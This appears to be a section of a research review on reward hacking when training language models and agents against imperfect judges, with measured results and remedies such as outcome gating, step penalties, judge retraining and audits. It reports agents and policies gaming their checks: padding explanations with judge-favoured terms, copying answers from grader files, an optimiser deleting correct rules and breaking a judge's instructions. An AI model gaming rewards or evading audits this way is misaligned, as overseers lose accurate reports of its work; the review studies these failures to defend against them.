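### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge can have many flaws, and a policy will not find all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which one it will exploit first. For each kind of response that might fool the judge, they multiply the probability $\hat p$ that the policy produces it by the probability that the judge accepts it:

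$$\text{exposure} = \hat p \times P(\text{judge accepts}).$$

With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 40% of the time earns about 4.1. The policy should therefore exploit the second pattern first, even though an audit of the judge alone would rank it as less serious.

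Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns, such as empty answers and unsupported claims to be correct, on seven judges of mathematical answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in nearly 175,000 responses, so they added them to its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%. They made three starting policies this way, with each pattern at a different rate in each policy, and then did 36 training runs with GRPO.

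The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all of them. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which pattern came first in six of those runs, and the policy's own rate did so in two. Exposure also gave the correct prediction in all six further runs that used only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data.

The experiment also shows that a more accurate judge can be worse to train on. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another judge was 93.3% accurate but accepted the patterns less often, and the policy exploited it in only one of three runs.

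All the exploitation happened on hard problems. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of responses, an accepted response in a group of eight gets an advantage of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}.$$

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, which are roughly its acceptance rates on hard and easy problems. An exploit therefore counts for more when genuine successes are rare, as they are in many long agent tasks.

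Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject one pattern by rule, exposure predicted which pattern would take over next in three of four runs, so fixing one flaw can lead the policy to exploit another. The method covers only patterns that the auditor already knows, and the evidence comes from one small policy solving mathematics problems, with patterns that the researchers had planted. Agent developers could also calculate exposure, but they would first need a list of the multi-step behaviours that might fool their judge.

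### Higher scores without better work from agents

There is less evidence on agents. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found audits of the checks used for agents but no studies of how errors in those checks affect training. A month later, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reported a clear case in video editing. The reward combined the final outcome with a judge's scores for individual turns. After update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the outcomes got worse. The agent still used its tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

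*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar failures in agents that review contracts and legal compliance. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to improve their scores from a judge. In one case, it told an agent to fill every explanation with terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding problems in contracts.

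Mistaken labels had an even worse effect. A software bug had labelled some contracts compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Wahi's optimiser changed only the model's instructions, not its weights, so reward hacking does not require gradient updates. The report describes one developer's own systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases and mostly single runs, so it shows that such failures happen in practice but not how common they are.

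Outcome checks have exploitable errors too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tool-use tasks with shortcuts available, such as copying answers from files meant for the grader. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, trained differently from the same base model, had a rate of 0.6%. The tests used finished models, so they cannot show which part of training caused the difference. Closing off the shortcuts cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing task success.

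### Rewarding good steps only when the job succeeds

One remedy is to gate the step rewards, paying them only if the final result is correct. *H²R* (2026), a method for mathematics, gives a correct solution with process score $p$ a reward of

$$0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4),$$

and gives an incorrect solution nothing. The weights match those in ScalePRM's formula, but a failed solution can no longer gain anything by collecting approved steps. The gate gave an accuracy of 45.65%, compared with 41.30% for a softer gate and 39.13% for none. The share of responses that were wrong but had high process scores was 0% with the gate, 18.7% with the softer one and 34.2% without one. All three accuracies are multiples of 1/46, so the differences may amount to only two or three problems. The change in hacking is much clearer.

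Gating has also worked for models that use tools. *What Broke & Why* reports that gating stopped an agent from raising its reward while its answers got worse. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model learns to use tools to judge long pieces of work. It searched too much without the gate and too little with only the final reward.

When almost every attempt fails, however, the gate rarely opens and the agent learns little from its good steps. *What Broke & Why* recommends starting with imitation, partial credit or easier tasks. The gate also misses any error that the outcome check misses. If the airline's check doesn't catch a false assurance to the customer, the gate will still reward the steps that led to it. Even when an attempt succeeds, the agent can increase its reward by inflating its process score.

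Developers can instead phase out the step rewards. The video-editing team reduced the weight of these rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, before the outcomes had begun to fall. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three kinds of tasks, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone, so the early step rewards did no lasting harm but hardly improved the result.

If no program can check the outcome, a second model can look for signs of exploitation and discount suspicious rewards. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), genuine high-scoring responses kept 78% to 82% of their reward, while exploits kept 5% to 7%. Heavier discounts began to suppress good responses as well.

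### Penalties on steps

A penalty on the number of steps directly counters splitting, and the best-performing reward in ScalePRM seems to need one. That reward does not penalize approved steps in failed solutions or credit rejected steps in successful ones, so it would protect a sensible fare check in a job that failed later. It reached 44.0% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the overall verdict alone. Without a step penalty, solutions kept getting longer until the scorer missed most of their errors and the reward no longer distinguished good steps from bad ones.

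The right number of steps for an agent depends on the task. Suppose training subtracts 0.02 from the reward for each step. A fare check that raises the chance of success from 0.51 to 0.80 is still worthwhile, but a required check that never changes the measured outcome now lowers the reward, so the agent would learn to skip it.

*Lean4AgenticRL* uses more specific penalties. Programs check each tool call for patterns such as repeated or empty commands, and give it −1 if they find one and 0 otherwise. Because these checks never give a positive reward, the agent gains nothing by adding steps to satisfy them. According to the paper, the checks prevent most of the common tricks, but such rules cover only behaviour the developer has thought of.

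### Retraining the scorer and adding judges

Updating the scorer on new trajectories lets it learn from the policy's latest behaviour. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, researchers fine-tuned a judge on patterns it had wrongly accepted. Over ten training runs, the average number of responses it wrongly accepted dropped from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. But a new search found other patterns that the improved judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Updating therefore has to continue throughout training, and someone has to supply correct labels for the new exploits, because a judge trained on its own labels will keep making the same errors.

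Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2% of the time. But voting gives no protection against a false assurance that all nine accept. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. In that study, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Nobody had tested these methods in reinforcement learning.

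Policies can also learn to fool a stronger judge held back for evaluation, so such a judge is only a partial safeguard. This happened in another experiment in the review, where the policies were trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict.

### Trusted checks and human audits

A small number of reliable labels can correct a scorer that makes systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was mostly enough where training had levelled off too early, but they needed it every second step where training had collapsed. In most cases the model kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

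Which examples get the reliable labels also matters. Cheng and colleagues found that random selection was enough when 10% of the problems had known answers. Another mathematics study in Gupta and Joshi's review based the reward on a majority vote among the model's own answers. In that study, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately.

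For agents, the trusted check will often be a person. Wahi reports one failure that only a human audit caught. An optimiser had replaced a judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, which caused errors that made the software record a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores were closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the system selected the broken version as an improvement.

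Wahi's other safeguards include test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals a leak, and held-out cases that the optimiser never sees. In the largest test, scores rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for improvement and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. These similar gains are evidence against memorisation, but if the same judge scores both sets, an agent that flatters the judge will improve on both.

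Small random audits catch widespread exploits but can easily miss new ones that are still rare. If an exploit appears in a share $s$ of jobs, an audit of $n$ jobs misses it with probability $(1-s)^n$. With 50 jobs, that probability is 0.5% if the exploit appears in 10% of jobs and 61% if it appears in 1%. Auditing the highest-scoring jobs should find exploits sooner, because training reinforces those jobs most. But it would give a biased picture of the agent's overall quality, so developers need some random checks too. Audits may also be too slow. If each job took 35 minutes to read, as long trajectories did for LongRCA's annotators, one person would need about 29 hours to read 50 jobs. Cheng and colleagues saw a training run collapse within five updates.
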